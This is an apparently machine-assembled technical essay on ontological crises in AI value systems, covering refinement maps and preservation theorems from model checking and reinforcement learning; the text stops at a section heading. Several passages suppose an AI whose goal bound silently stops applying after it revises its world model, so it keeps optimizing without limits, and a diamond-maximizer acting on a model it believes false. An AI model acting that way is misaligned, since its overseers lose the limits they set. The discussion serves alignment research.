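# Why abstraction-refinement guarantees do not settle the ontological-crisis problem

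## What an ontological crisis is and what a refinement map does

An ontological crisis arises when an agent has a goal that refers to things in its model of the world, and then comes to believe a different model that does not contain them. *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (de Blanc, 2011) posed the problem for artificial agents. People can experience something similar. The entry on the term at LessWrong, a forum and wiki on reasoning and AI, gives the example of a believer who loses faith in God and finds that old motives no longer make sense. The problem is more literal for a program that scores situations, because it needs those situations described in the format its programmers chose, and the new model uses a different format.

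Formal methods (the mathematical checking of hardware and software designs) and reinforcement learning (in which a program learns from rewards) both have theorems that transfer a property from a simple model to a more detailed one. If those theorems applied to an AI that had just revised its model of physics, a limit on its goal would still hold after the revision. But the theorems assume a map between the two models, and how such an AI could get one is an open question.

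### Models, goals and bounds

The term "world model" covers predictive dynamics models and learned simulators, among other things, and different models may describe the world at different levels of abstraction (Zhu, 2026, *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents*). A narrower definition is enough for discussing goals. Under this definition, a model consists of a set of states S, a set of actions A, and transition probabilities P(s′ | s, a), which give the probability of reaching state s′ after taking action a in state s. For example, a delivery robot might divide a building into four rooms. Its states are the rooms, and its actions are the doors it can try. If the door to the laboratory sticks one time in ten, then P(laboratory | corridor, try the door) is 0.9.

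*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) defines a world model as an approximation to these probabilities with a bounded error. Adding a reward function r(s, a) and a discount factor γ gives a Markov decision process, the standard setting of reinforcement learning. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action. The agent looks for a policy, a rule for choosing actions, that maximizes the expected value of Σ γᵗ r(sₜ, aₜ). The discount factor usually lies between 0 and 1 and makes later rewards count for less. At γ = 0.9, a reward of 1 received ten steps from now is worth about 0.35.

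An ontology is the set of states, objects and variables that the agent's model uses. An ontological crisis requires a change in the set of states, S, which ordinary learning leaves unchanged. If the robot learns that the door actually sticks three times in ten, it updates the probabilities, P, but not S, and the goal of being in the storeroom keeps its meaning. The definition in Richens and colleagues covers only this kind of learning, since it takes the states as given and allows error only in the probabilities.

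A goal can be a utility function U, which assigns a number to every state, or a set of states that the agent must reach now, at the next step or eventually. Either way, the goal is defined only over S. A goal defined over the agent's sensor readings instead would survive any revision of physics, because the set of possible readings stays the same. De Blanc finds this unsatisfactory because the builders care about what happens in the environment, and a reward signal is only a proxy for that, which the agent may try to manipulate.

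Some goals also carry a limit, or goal bound. Unlike a penalty, a bound can't be traded off against reward. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes an agent that is penalized 100 points for a collision and may still choose to collide if it expects to earn more elsewhere. The simplest bound is a forbidden region, a set of states F that the agent must never enter.

A budget limits a total instead. The usual formalism, the constrained Markov decision process, adds a cost c(s, a) and a limit d, and allows only policies whose expected discounted cost, E[Σ γᵗ c(sₜ, aₜ)], is at most d. *SGPC* (2026), a paper on safe reinforcement learning, uses one cost and one limit, while *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* (2025) allows several costs, each with its own limit. A forbidden region F is a budget with a limit of 0, where c is 1 inside F and 0 outside it. The remaining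 form is a stopping level, a value k of some measured quantity u(s) at which the agent has done enough, as in "make a thousand diamonds, then stop".

### The crisis as de Blanc posed it

De Blanc explains why programmers might write a goal in an ontology that the agent will later discard. They can assign utilities by hand only to states they understand. They usually understand an ontology they designed themselves, but one that the agent has learned from experience may mean nothing to them. However, an agent that can never change its ontology is not very powerful. De Blanc therefore considers an agent that starts with an ontology its programmers understand and a goal defined in it, then upgrades its ontology.

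He reduces the problem to two ontologies, an old O₀ and a new O₁. The agent's goal is a function U from O₀ to the real numbers. The agent now believes O₁ models its environment more accurately, but U assigns no value to any state of O₁. Until the agent translates U to O₁, it has no goal to plan with.

His example is an agent whose model of the world is based on classical physics and whose goal is to hold a region of space at a particular temperature. Temperature depends on the movement of atoms, so the goal does too. In a quantum ontology, atoms are no longer clearly defined objects, and the agent's new model may not include them at all. Physicists can recover temperature from quantum theory, but their derivation is not part of the agent's goal, and something has to connect the two.

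De Blanc also imagines programmers who prepare for the crisis by specifying a family of possible ontologies and using a procedure to translate the goal into each one before switching the agent on. This helps only with ontologies in the family, and it requires the same translation procedure at an earlier stage.

### The AI that makes diamond

In *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*, a research agenda from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Soares and Fallenstein (2014) describe a more general technical problem that they call ontology identification. They ask how to find a goal's ontology inside a world model, and which kinds of world model permit this.

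The standard illustration is an AI whose only goal is to produce as much diamond as possible. Arbital's page *Ontology identification problem* explains that diamond was chosen because it can be defined precisely, as carbon atoms covalently bonded to four other carbon atoms, which avoids the vagueness of human values. Suppose the programmers know atomic physics but not nuclear physics. The AI's model represents a carbon atom as a basic object, say of type 6, with a list of the atoms it is bound to. The goal is then a very short program that counts the type-6 objects whose list contains exactly four other type-6 objects.

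Now the AI discovers nuclei. Its best model contains protons, neutrons and electrons but no objects of type 6, so the program returns zero for every future that this model predicts. Soares (2015) points out in *The Value Learning Problem* that the AI still acts. Suppose it gives probability 0.999 to the nuclear model and 0.001 to a contrived model that still has basic carbon atoms somewhere. The expected utility of an action is 0.999 × 0 plus 0.001 × the diamond it yields in the contrived model. The first term is the same for every action, so the AI chooses the action that yields the most diamond in the contrived model, even though it considers that model almost certainly false.

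Arbital describes what that world might look like. If the AI can only consider hypotheses in which everything is made of classical atoms, the simplest one that fits the results of quantum experiments is that an enormous computer, itself made of atoms, simulates quantum physics and controls the AI's camera feed. The AI would then try to make diamond in the outer universe that houses the computer. It is not obvious what the AI would do here.

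The example involves two separate difficulties. Arbital calls the first "unknown substrate": the programmers may not know what the world is made of. They can define carbon by its six protons and protons by their quarks, but there may still be something beneath the quarks. The second, "unknown representation", would trouble even programmers with perfect physics, who might know exactly what a diamond is but not which numbers in the AI's model represent one. A technical tutorial on LessWrong describes programmers who show the AI graphite and a diamond on its webcam, watch which parts of the model respond, and lose track of those representations when the AI revises them to save computation. Arbital expects this sort of problem first, since an AI is likely to find a more efficient way to represent diamond long before it finds a new layer of matter. A map between the states of two models addresses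 the substrate difficulty, but it presupposes that someone, or something, can already read both models.

A commenter on the Arbital page objects that the problem arises only because the toy example hard-codes diamond, which no serious design would do. The commenter argues that a system would instead learn what "diamond" or "programmer" means from its perceptions, and could use the same mechanism again under the new physics. Soares considers a similar idea, in which the system reinterprets its old training labels each time it finds a better world model. He calls it promising but says it needs new ideas before it is close to a formal proposal. The objection is a sound criticism of hard-coded goals, but its solution moves the job of translation from the programmer to a learning process, and the old examples may not settle cases that only the new model reveals.

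Carbon-14 is such a case. It forms the same chemical bonds as ordinary carbon but has two extra neutrons, and an AI that knew only atoms never had a reason to tell the two apart. Arbital compares asking whether a diamond made of carbon-14 counts as diamond to asking whether a chimpanzee is a person, and concludes that redefining a category in terms of its parts can also decide a question of value.

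### The refinement map

A refinement map φ is a function from the states of the fine model to the states of the coarse model. The coarse model is the old one, with fewer distinctions, and the fine model is the new one, with more. The direction matters. Suppose the delivery robot replaces its four rooms with 400 floor squares. Each square lies in one room, so the question of which room a square belongs to has a single answer. The question of which square the storeroom is has about a hundred answers, and no function comes out of it. Goals travel the opposite way to φ. If U scores rooms, then

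U_fine(s) = U(φ(s))

scores squares: look up the room, then look up its score. De Blanc's translated goal is this same composition, U∘φ, except that his φ returns a probability for each old state instead of a single old state, and he has to construct it from the structure of the two models. For the diamond-maker, φ would turn every nucleus with six protons into an object of type 6 and every shared pair of electrons into an entry on the list of bonds, and the old counting program could run on the result. Another φ would do the same for all carbon except carbon-14. Both are refinement maps, and they yield different goals.

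Bounds translate by the same rule, φ first and the coarse bound second, which gives the pulled-back bound.

| Goal bound | In the coarse model | Pulled back to the fine model |
|---|---|---|
| Forbidden region | never enter a state in F | never enter a state s with φ(s) in F |
| Budget | expected Σ γᵗ c(sₜ, aₜ) ≤ d | expected Σ γᵗ c(φ(sₜ), aₜ) ≤ d |
| Stopping level | stop once u(s) ≥ k | stop once u(φ(s)) ≥ k |

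The line for budgets assumes that the two models have the same actions and the same time-step length. A robot that now moves square by square would already violate that assumption.

Not every change of ontology just adds detail. *Ontology Identification Problem In Computational Agents* (2016), a University of Tartu thesis, argues that ontology identification covers many problems of unequal difficulty, and that changes of granularity are one broad category of them. The step from rooms to squares is a change of granularity, and the step from atoms to nuclei is close to one. De Blanc's quantum case is less clear, because a quantum state need not correspond to any one arrangement of classical atoms. When it doesn't, there may be no φ of this simple kind.

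### The missing input

Theorems about abstraction and refinement take as given a coarse model, a fine model and a map φ between them. If φ can be shown to meet certain conditions, then a property of the coarse model also holds in the fine one. An agent in an ontological crisis has the two models and a goal that belongs to the old one, but it has to produce φ itself. The thesis to test is that the theorems, however strong, therefore leave the problem of the crisis unsolved.

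A fair reply is that new theories often explain why the old ones worked. An AI that has learned why nuclei with six protons behave the way its carbon atoms did already has most of a map between the old theory and the new one. Carbon-14 suggests that the map may still be incomplete. How much of the map the evidence fixes, and whether the rest matters, depend on what the goal is for.

The rest can matter a great deal for a goal bound. Soares quotes the computer scientist Stuart Russell's observation that a system which optimises a function of some variables will often push the others to extreme values. One response is to build an agent that does not push so hard, and Soares mentions such "limited optimization" as a promising avenue. But such an agent is safe only while its limit keeps its meaning. If the robot's new model contains squares and no rooms, a test for "is this the laboratory?" fails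 on every square, so nothing is forbidden. If a cost function assigns no cost to anything, the agent never uses up its budget, and if a diamond counter always reads zero, it never reaches a thousand. If the rest of the goal breaks at the same time, the agent at least loses what it was pursuing. It is more dangerous if the goal survives the change of ontology but its bound does not, because the agent then carries on competently without a limit. The LessWrong entry on ontological crises warns that a change of ontology can go undetected until something goes wrong.

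## What the preservation theorems prove once the map is given

Preservation theorems carry a property from the coarse model to the fine one. They differ in what they transfer and in what they require of the refinement map φ. The simulation theorem, from formal methods, transfers the property that a system never enters some region. The homomorphism theorem, from reinforcement learning, transfers expected rewards and costs if the two models match exactly. If they match only approximately, a weaker version bounds the difference between their values.

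### The cart and its load

Suppose an agent controls a cart. Its coarse model has two states, Yard and Street, and two actions. "Stay" leaves the cart where it is, and "move" takes it to the other place. The goal bound is "never in Street".

The agent then discovers that the cart and its load are separate objects. Its fine model records the cart's place x and the load's place y, with 0 for the yard and 1 for the street, so there are four states: (0,0), (0,1), (1,0) and (1,1). "Stay" changes nothing and "move" flips both x and y. The agent also finds a new action, "unhitch-and-send", which flips only y. (The mechanics are odd, since moving the cart while the load is at the other end brings the load back the opposite way, but they keep the arithmetic short.)

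None of the four fine states is called Street, so the old bound has no meaning in the fine model. Suppose we are given the map φ(x, y) = x. It sends a fine state to Yard if the cart is in the yard and to Street if the cart is in the street, regardless of where the load is.

### Regions that a system never leaves

Model checking is an automated search through the possible states of a program or circuit for violations of some required property. Real designs often have too many states to search. Clarke, Grumberg and Long (1994), in *Model Checking and Abstraction*, showed how to search a smaller model instead and transfer the result. Their method uses a map from the states of the program to the states of the smaller model, and it requires what is here called the simulation condition:

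- φ sends every state in which the fine model can start to a state in which the coarse model can start.
- If the fine model can step from s to s′, then the coarse model can step from φ(s) to φ(s′).

The coarse model may contain extra steps that the fine model never takes, but it must not lack any.

Let K be a set of coarse states that the coarse model never leaves, meaning that it starts in K and every step from a state in K ends in K. By the theorem, the fine model never leaves the pulled-back region, the set of fine states s with φ(s) in K.

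The proof is by induction on the number of steps. Let s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on be any path through the fine model. The state φ(s₀) is in K because φ sends starting states to starting states. Suppose that φ(sₙ) is in K. The fine model steps from sₙ to sₙ₊₁, so by the simulation condition the coarse model can step from φ(sₙ) to φ(sₙ₊₁). No step leaves K, so φ(sₙ₊₁) is in K. This holds for every n and every path, which proves the theorem. For a forbidden region F, K is everything outside F.

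In the cart example, the agent must first rule out "move", because that action lets the coarse model leave the Yard. With only "stay" left, the coarse model never leaves the region K = {Yard}. In the fine model, the agent may then use "stay" and "unhitch-and-send", neither of which changes x, so φ maps every step it can take from x = 0 to a step from Yard to Yard. The simulation condition holds, and a cart that starts in the yard satisfies the pulled-back bound x = 0 forever. The state (0,1), with the cart in the yard and the load in the street, also satisfies this bound.

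Clarke and colleagues proved the theorem for a much larger class of properties, written in a temporal logic (a formal language for statements about what happens over time). They translate each coarse statement into a fine one by replacing "the variable has the abstract value d" with "the variable has one of the values that the map sends to d". For the cart, "in Yard" becomes "in (0,0) or (0,1)", which is the pulled-back bound again.

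Only properties of all possible paths transfer from the coarse model to the fine one. A statement that some path exists may be true in the coarse model and false in the fine one, because the coarse model can contain extra steps. For example, the delivery robot's four-room model might include a step from the corridor to the laboratory because some corridor square adjoins the laboratory door, but a robot on a corridor square that shelves have blocked off can't take that step. The theorem therefore suits goal bounds such as "never in Street", which are statements about all paths. It doesn't guarantee that the agent can still do its job without entering the Street, because that is a statement that some path exists.

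The transfer also runs only from the coarse model to the fine one. If the coarse model violates a bound, the fine model may still satisfy it, since the violation may depend on a step that the fine model lacks. Clarke and colleagues give a stricter condition under which truth transfers both ways, but in their experience it allows very little simplification.

They applied the method to actual circuit designs, including a multiplier for pairs of 16-bit numbers that was impractical to check directly. They replaced one input and the output by their remainders on division by 5, then repeated the check for 7, 9, 11 and 32. No two of these numbers share a factor, and their product is 110,880, which exceeds the 65,536 possible outputs, so the five remainders together determine the output exactly. The verification took slightly less than 30 minutes on a workstation of the time. A multiplier that always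 reported an overflow would have passed the same test, so they checked a further property using a different map that kept only the approximate size of each number. Both maps were sound, but each preserved only the properties that could be stated in its own coarse model.

### When rewards and probabilities match exactly

The simulation condition constrains which steps are possible but not how probable they are. This is enough to preserve a guarantee that the system never enters a forbidden region. A budget limits an expected total cost, so preserving a guarantee about it requires a map that also preserves probabilities and costs.

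A homomorphism is such a map. Write r₀ and P₀ for the rewards and transition probabilities of the coarse model, and r₁ and P₁ for those of the fine model. For each fine state s and fine action a, let g(s, a) be the coarse action that a counts as. A homomorphism meets two conditions:

r₁(s, a) = r₀(φ(s), g(s, a))

Σ P₁(s′ | s, a), summed over all s′ with φ(s′) = z, equals P₀(z | φ(s), g(s, a)), for every coarse state z.

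The first condition makes the immediate rewards equal. The second makes the total probability of landing in a coarse state equal to the probability that the coarse model gives for that state, however the total is divided among the fine states inside it. In every fine state, each coarse action must also have at least one fine action that maps to it. Jiang, Kulesza and Singh (2015), in *Abstraction Selection in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, give the definition for models whose actions keep their names, and note that the general version also lets actions be merged or swapped.

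The cart needs the general version because its fine model has an extra action. Its actions are deterministic, so the transition condition only requires that taking an action and then applying φ gives the same result as applying φ and then taking the corresponding coarse action. Four states and three actions make twelve cases, but three lines cover them all because y never affects what happens to x.

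| Fine action | Result from (x, y) | Result seen through φ | Counts as |
|---|---|---|---|
| stay | (x, y) | x | stay |
| move | (1 − x, 1 − y) | 1 − x | move |
| unhitch-and-send | (x, 1 − y) | x | stay |

The reward condition here uses a cost instead of a reward. The coarse model assigns a cost of 1 to each step in the Street and 0 to each step in the Yard. Pulling this cost back through φ gives each fine state (x, y) a cost of x. The conditions hold in every case, so φ is a homomorphism.

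The theorem concerns a policy that the agent carries over from the coarse model. In a fine state s, the agent looks up φ(s), finds the action that the coarse policy would choose there, and takes any fine action that counts as it. Let V₀ be the expected discounted reward of the coarse policy and V₁ that of the carried-over policy. Then

V₁(s) = V₀(φ(s))

for every fine state s.

The proof is by induction on n, the number of steps over which the two reward totals are compared. With no steps, both totals are zero. The induction hypothesis is that the totals agree for n steps from every state. Over n + 1 steps, the immediate rewards agree by the reward condition, and the remaining n steps contribute γ times the average n-step total from the next state s′. By the hypothesis, that total depends only on φ(s′), so the fine states inside each coarse state can be grouped. By the transition condition,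 each group has the same probability as its coarse state. The averages therefore agree, and so do the totals for n + 1 steps. Letting n go to infinity gives the result.

Optimal policies carry over by nearly the same argument, with the best action at each step replacing the action a given policy prescribes. Every fine action counts as some coarse action and every coarse action has a fine counterpart, so the two models have the same set of action values and the same maximum. An optimal coarse policy therefore remains optimal in the fine model, even compared with policies that use details φ discards.

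This result has a long history in reinforcement learning. Dean and Givan (1997), in *Model Minimization in Markov Decision Processes*, adapted methods for shrinking finite automata to find a smaller model that an agent could solve in place of the original. Li, Walsh and Littman (2006) put the various proposals into a single framework, and *Transferring State Abstractions Between MDPs* reviews five types of abstraction in light of that work. Some types require two states to have equal rewards and transition probabilities before they can merge, as here, while others require only equal optimal values.

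The same proof covers expected-cost limits, with the cost c in place of the reward r. The expected discounted cost of a carried-over policy from s equals that of the coarse policy from φ(s), so if the coarse policy stays within a limit d, the carried-over policy does too. For instance, a cart that starts in the Yard and moves at every step has costs of 0, 1, 0, 1, …. With γ = 0.9, these add up to 0.9/(1 − 0.81), or about 4.74. In the fine model, x follows the same sequence from both (0,0) and (0,1), so the total is again about 4.74. The policy therefore meets a limit of 5 but exceeds a limit of 4 in both models.

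The best policy within a budget also carries over. For any fine policy, including one that reacts to where the load is, we can add up the expected discounted visits to each state-action pair and combine the totals for pairs that map to the same coarse pair. The transition condition guarantees that some coarse policy, possibly randomized, produces exactly these combined totals. That policy earns the same reward at the same cost, so knowing the extra detail never lets the agent earn more within its budget.

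### When they match only approximately

Exact matches are rare. Abel, Hershkowitz and Littman (2017), in *Near Optimal Behavior via Approximate State Abstraction*, point out that often no two situations are identical, so an exact abstraction has little to merge. In practice, a fine model will usually contain small effects that the coarse one left out. For example, a loaded cart may be slightly more likely to roll.

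An approximate homomorphism allows two errors. The reward error ε_r is the largest difference between r₁(s, a) and the corresponding coarse reward. The transition error ε_p concerns the probabilities of the next coarse state. For each s and a, add up the absolute differences between the fine and coarse probabilities over all coarse states. The largest such sum is ε_p. If rewards lie between 0 and R_max, the values of a carried-over policy in the two models differ by at most

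ε_r/(1 − γ) + γ ε_p R_max/(2(1 − γ)²).

The sum of absolute differences is called the L1 distance. Even-Dar and Mansour (2003), in *Approximate Equivalence of Markov Decision Processes*, recommend it over the largest single difference for finding small approximate models. The largest difference can be misleading. If 100 possible next states each have a probability that is wrong by 0.01, the largest difference is only 0.01, but the L1 distance is 1 and half of the probability is assigned to the wrong states.

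The proof again looks one step ahead. Let Δ be the largest difference between V₁(s) and V₀(φ(s)). The immediate rewards differ by at most ε_r. The values of the next states differ by at most Δ, which the discount reduces to γΔ. The remaining error comes from averaging over the wrong next states. Values range from 0 to R_max/(1 − γ), and the misplaced probability is at most ε_p/2, since any probability that one state gains another must lose. This contributes at most γ(ε_p/2)R_max/(1 − γ). Altogether,

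Δ ≤ ε_r + γ ε_p R_max/(2(1 − γ)) + γΔ,

and solving for Δ gives the bound.

*An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma* (Lobel and Parr, 2024) gives the same constants for R_max = 1 and two models with the same set of states. (Its "simulation lemma" is this approximate result and is unrelated to the simulation condition above.) The case with a map reduces to this one if we expand the coarse model to the fine states, dividing each coarse state's probability among its fine states in the proportions that the fine model uses. This adds no L1 error. Jiang and colleagues prove two lemmas that together give the same constants for the optimal values of the two models.

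Suppose ε_r and ε_p are both 0.01, γ is 0.99 and R_max is 1. The rewards contribute 0.01/0.01 = 1, and the transitions contribute 0.99 × 0.01/(2 × 0.0001) = 49.5, for a total of 50.5. The largest possible value is 1/(1 − γ) = 100, so errors of one percent give a bound about half as wide as the whole range.

Part of this is slack in the proof. Lobel and Parr observe that the step-by-step argument lets the two models diverge by a further ε_p at every step, until it has counted more misplaced probability than exists. They track instead how much the two distributions still overlap, and for R_max = 1 they obtain

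1/(1 − γ) − (1 − ε_r)/(1 − γ(1 − ε_p/2)).

They also show that no smaller bound is possible, using two models whose values differ by exactly this amount. In one, the agent stays forever in a state with reward 1. In the other, the state has reward 1 − ε_r, and at each step the agent has a probability of ε_p/2 of moving to a state with reward 0 that it can never leave. With the numbers above, a 0.5% chance of that move at each step and the slightly lower reward reduce the value from 100 to 66.2. The table gives both bounds for the same errors of 0.01 and three discount factors.

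| γ | Largest possible value | Original bound | Lobel and Parr's bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 10 | 0.55 | 0.53 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 50.5 | 33.8 |
| 0.999 | 1,000 | 5,005 | 835 |

The theorem gives an informative bound on lost value for an agent that looks about ten steps ahead. If the agent looks a thousand steps ahead, the original bound is five times the largest possible value, and even the best possible bound allows the agent to lose most of that value.

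The guarantee is even weaker for an agent that wants the best policy. If it uses the coarse model's optimal policy, the loss compared with the true optimum can be twice the value error, because the coarse model may overrate the policy it selects and underrate the truly optimal one. At γ = 0.99, this doubling raises the tight bound to 67.6 and the original bound to 101, which excludes nothing because the maximum possible loss is 100. Other published bounds are looser. Abel and colleagues' bound for merging states with similar rewards and transitions grows with the number of fine states and with 1/(1 − γ)³. With ε = 0.01 and only two fine states, it is 39,800.

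These are worst cases, so a weak guarantee does not imply a large loss. Abel and colleagues also ran experiments in several simulated environments, where approximate abstraction made the tasks smaller with limited loss of performance. That is good evidence for using abstraction to save computation, but it is not enough to support a goal bound, which is meant to hold even when things go badly.

For a budget, the theorem applies with costs in place of rewards. If costs lie between 0 and 1 and the errors are as above, a policy may cost up to 33.8 more in the fine model than in the coarse one. To stay within a budget of d, the agent can plan with a coarse limit of d − 33.8, but if d is less than 33.8, no coarse policy gives the required assurance. The agent can't lower the limit this way for a forbidden region F, because the limit is already zero. Even if the coarse model gives entering F a probability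 of 0, an ε_p of 0.01 permits a probability of 0.005 at every step in the fine model, so the chance of having entered F can exceed one half after 139 steps.

Learned models raise a related difficulty, since a guarantee about them may hold only on average. *Distillation of RL Policies with Formal Guarantees via Variational Abstraction* (2021) uses a bisimulation distance, which is zero when two states behave identically, to measure how well a compressed model represents the original. The distance is small on average when certain errors that can be estimated locally are small. This may be adequate for expected reward, but a rarely visited state with a large error could be the one the bound was meant to exclude.

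So far each coarse step has corresponded to one fine step, which is not true of the delivery robot once it moves square by square. *Realizable Abstractions* (2025) treats a case of this kind in hierarchical reinforcement learning, where a short routine of fine actions carries out each coarse action. If α and β are the errors permitted in these routines, the value of the resulting fine policy falls short of the coarse value by at most

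α/(1 − γ)² + βN/((1 − γ)²(1 − γ̄)),

where N is the number of coarse states and γ̄ is the coarse model's own discount factor. This limits how much reward the agent can lose in passing to the fine model. A budget needs a limit in the other direction, on how much more the fine policy can cost than the coarse one promised. To get it from this theorem, the same routines would have to meet the error conditions for the reward and for the cost with its sign reversed.

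### Where the map enters the proofs

All of these proofs assume the map φ. In the simulation theorem, the induction is about φ(s₀), φ(s₁) and so on, and without φ there is no coarse path to compare with the fine one. In the homomorphism theorem, φ determines which fine probabilities to add together. The approximate theorem also depends on φ. Its bound contains only ε_r, ε_p, γ and R_max, but ε_r and ε_p are distances between the fine and coarse models under φ, so a different φ gives different errors. *Information-Theoretic Considerations in Batch Reinforcement Learning* (Chen and Jiang, 2019) describes the grouping of states under φ as something that "encodes one's prior knowledge of equivalent or similar states".

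An agent with two models can use the theorems' conditions to test a proposed map. It checks every state and action, and rejects the map if a condition fails. The check for the cart took three lines. But passing the test does not show that φ is the only map that passes, and for the cart a second map also passes.

The test is also weaker in an ontological crisis than in ordinary reinforcement learning, where the environment supplies rewards for the fine states, so the reward condition can fail and expose a bad map. An agent in a crisis gets rewards or costs for its fine states only by pulling the old ones back through φ, so the reward condition holds by construction for every φ. Setting the cost of (x, y) to x above already decided whether a load in the street counts as being "in Street". Only the transition condition can still test the map, and it concerns how the cart and the load move.

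## Where verification and reinforcement learning get the map

In practice, either an engineer who knows both models writes the refinement map, an algorithm computes it from a complete description of the fine model, or a program learns it from samples of an environment that nobody has described in detail. The guarantees get weaker as less is known about the fine model.

### An engineer writes it

Suppose a specification describes a queue as a sequence of elements, and a program stores those elements in an array. To prove the program correct, someone has to say which sequence each array represents. *Auxiliary Variables in TLA+* (Lamport and Merz, 2017) traces this approach to the computer scientist Tony Hoare, who in 1972 called this mapping an abstraction function. The programmer can usually supply it easily, having chosen the array to represent the queue.

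Abadi and Lamport (1988), in *The Existence of Refinement Mappings*, asked when such a map exists. They split each state into a part that is visible from outside, such as the keys pressed and the text on a screen, and an internal part. The fine specification "implements" the coarse one if the coarse specification allows every visible behaviour that the fine one allows. A refinement map must meet four conditions:

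- It leaves the visible part of the state unchanged.
- It sends starting states to starting states.
- It sends each step of the fine model to a step of the coarse model, or to no change at all.
- It sends every behaviour that the fine specification allows to one that meets the coarse specification's further requirements, which usually concern what must eventually happen.

The conditions on starting states and steps are the same simulation condition, loosened to allow fine steps that leave the coarse state unchanged. A robot that crosses a room square by square takes many such steps. They don't affect a constraint that forbids a region, but they do affect one that sets a discounted budget, because discounting depends on the number of steps.

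The visible part connects the two specifications. Abadi and Lamport give the example of a register whose initial value is the integer −3 in one specification and the bits 1111100 in the other. Whether these agree depends on how the bits encode an integer, since they mean −3 in one's complement and −4 in two's complement. Abadi and Lamport take this interpretation as given, and then assume that both specifications have the same visible states.

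An AI in an ontological crisis has something similar, since its sensor readings and motor commands can keep their format when its model of the world changes. In verification, internal states only help to describe visible behaviour, so two engineers who find different maps have both proved the program correct, as long as each map meets the conditions. But an AI's goal may concern internal states, such as whether the cart is in the street, and then the choice of map matters, as it did with carbon-14.

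### When the fine model remembers too little

A correct program may have no refinement map to its specification. Lamport and Merz illustrate this with a server that receives integers one at a time. It replies "Hi" if the latest integer is the largest so far, "Lo" if it is the smallest, "Both" if it is both and "None" if it is neither. One specification stores the set of all integers received, and another stores only the smallest and largest. The two specifications allow exactly the same sequences of inputs and replies, so each implements the other.

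Taking the smallest and largest members maps the set to the pair, but no function maps the pair back to the set. After the inputs 1, 5 and after the inputs 1, 3, 5, the second specification is in the same state, with the pair (1, 5) in memory and "Hi" as its last reply. The first specification has stored {1, 5} in one case and {1, 3, 5} in the other, and a function can't return both for the same state.

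The remedy is a history variable, an extra variable h that records past events and never affects what the system does. Here h starts empty and gains each integer that arrives. The enlarged specification still allows the same conversations, and setting the stored set equal to h maps it to the first specification.

An AI could run into the same difficulty if its new model keeps less information than its old one. Suppose its goal includes the rule "never accept the same integer twice". The old model's state shows whether 3 has already arrived, but the new model's state, the pair (1, 5), doesn't. A history variable restores the rule only if the AI has a record of the inputs from before it changed models.

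History variables can't help when the coarse model fixes an outcome earlier than the fine one does. *Prophecy Made Simple* (Lamport and Merz, 2020) describes an algorithm with this property. Several writers each own a memory register, and a reader takes a snapshot of all the registers at a single moment. The reader reads the registers one at a time and repeats this until two passes in a row agree. The specification describes the same operation as an instantaneous read of the whole memory.

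Suppose a writer changes its register just after the reader's second pass has read it. If nothing else changes, the two passes agree and the reader returns the old value, so the instantaneous read must have come before the write. If another writer then changes a register the reader hasn't reached yet, the reader has to keep reading and returns the new value, so the instantaneous read must come after the write. The algorithm's state at the moment of the write doesn't determine which of these will happen.

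Abadi and Lamport introduced prophecy variables for such cases. A prophecy variable predicts what the system will do, and the specification with the variable added allows only behaviours that match the prediction. Lamport and Merz admit that they never managed to define the original kind for a realistic example, and they propose a simpler kind that predicts which of several actions will come next. They use a separate device, the stuttering variable, when the coarse model takes more steps than the fine one. It adds steps to the fine model in which only the stuttering variable changes.

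A prophecy variable works well in a proof, which can cover every possible guess, but it is less useful to an agent that must respect a bound while it acts. If φ(s) depends on the future, the agent can't tell from its present state whether it is in the forbidden region.

### What the existence theorem assumes

Abadi and Lamport prove that if the fine specification implements the coarse one and three technical conditions hold, then one can add a history variable and a prophecy variable to the fine specification so that a refinement map exists.

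Machine closure means that the fine specification's long-run requirements do not rule out any finite sequence of steps that its state machine permits. *Eternity Variables to Prove Simulation of Specifications* (Hesselink 2005) gives a program that lacks this property. Whenever the counter is 0, the program sets it to any positive number. Otherwise it subtracts 2, and the counter must return to 0 infinitely often. The state machine permits setting the counter to 3, but the counter then goes to 1 and −1 and never returns to 0. Without machine closure, a specification could permit every step and restrict behavior only through its long-run requirements, in which case a map that works step by step would have nothing to match.

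Finite invisible nondeterminism requires that, after any finite stretch of the coarse specification's visible behaviour, there are only finitely many possibilities for what has happened internally. Suppose the coarse specification picks a hidden number at the start, counts up that many times and stops, while the fine one counts up and eventually stops without having picked a number. Their visible behaviour is the same, but the coarse specification violates the condition because the hidden number has infinitely many possible values. A prophecy variable of the original kind may choose among only finitely many values in each state, because choosing from an infinite range can change which behaviours are possible.

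The coarse specification must also be internally continuous, meaning that whenever it disallows a complete behaviour, the visible part of that behaviour and some finite portion of the whole are together enough to show this. A specification can fail this condition if a hidden flag, set at the start, records whether a count will ever stop. An endless count with the flag set to "will stop" is disallowed. But the visible part, an endless count, is allowed because the flag could have been set the other way, and every finite portion of the disallowed behaviour also occurs in some count that does stop.

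These conditions are not a serious obstacle for a forbidden region. "Never enter F" is a safety property, meaning that any violation shows up after finitely many steps. Abadi and Lamport show that one can always obtain a map if the coarse specification states only a safety property and both specifications have a suitable form. Hesselink relaxes the conditions further by replacing prophecy variables with "eternity variables", whose values are fixed before the system starts. He drops machine closure and finite invisible nondeterminism, and instead of internal continuity he requires only that the coarse system may stop whenever the fine one may.

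The stronger theorem is less useful than it looks. Lamport and Merz adapt Hesselink's proof by letting a single constant encode the system's entire behaviour, past and future. The map then looks up the matching coarse behaviour. They say that this only puts "a state-based veneer over a behavioral proof" and makes the states too complex for a model checker to handle.

Abadi and Lamport's own proof has a similar structure. It adds two variables to the fine model's state: a history variable, which stores everything the fine model has done, and a prophecy variable, which stores a coarse history with the same visible behaviour. The map returns the last state of that stored coarse history. An AI could imitate this by running its old model alongside the new one and keeping the old model's state consistent with its sensor readings.

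That works only while the fine specification implements the coarse one, meaning that the old model allows what the sensors show. But an agent often abandons a model because observations contradict it. For instance, carbon-14 decays into nitrogen. The nuclear model allows this, but in a model where atoms are basic objects, nothing turns a carbon atom into a nitrogen atom. Once a detector registers the decay, the AI's old model forbids the visible behaviour, so the theorem no longer applies.

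### An algorithm computes it from the fine model

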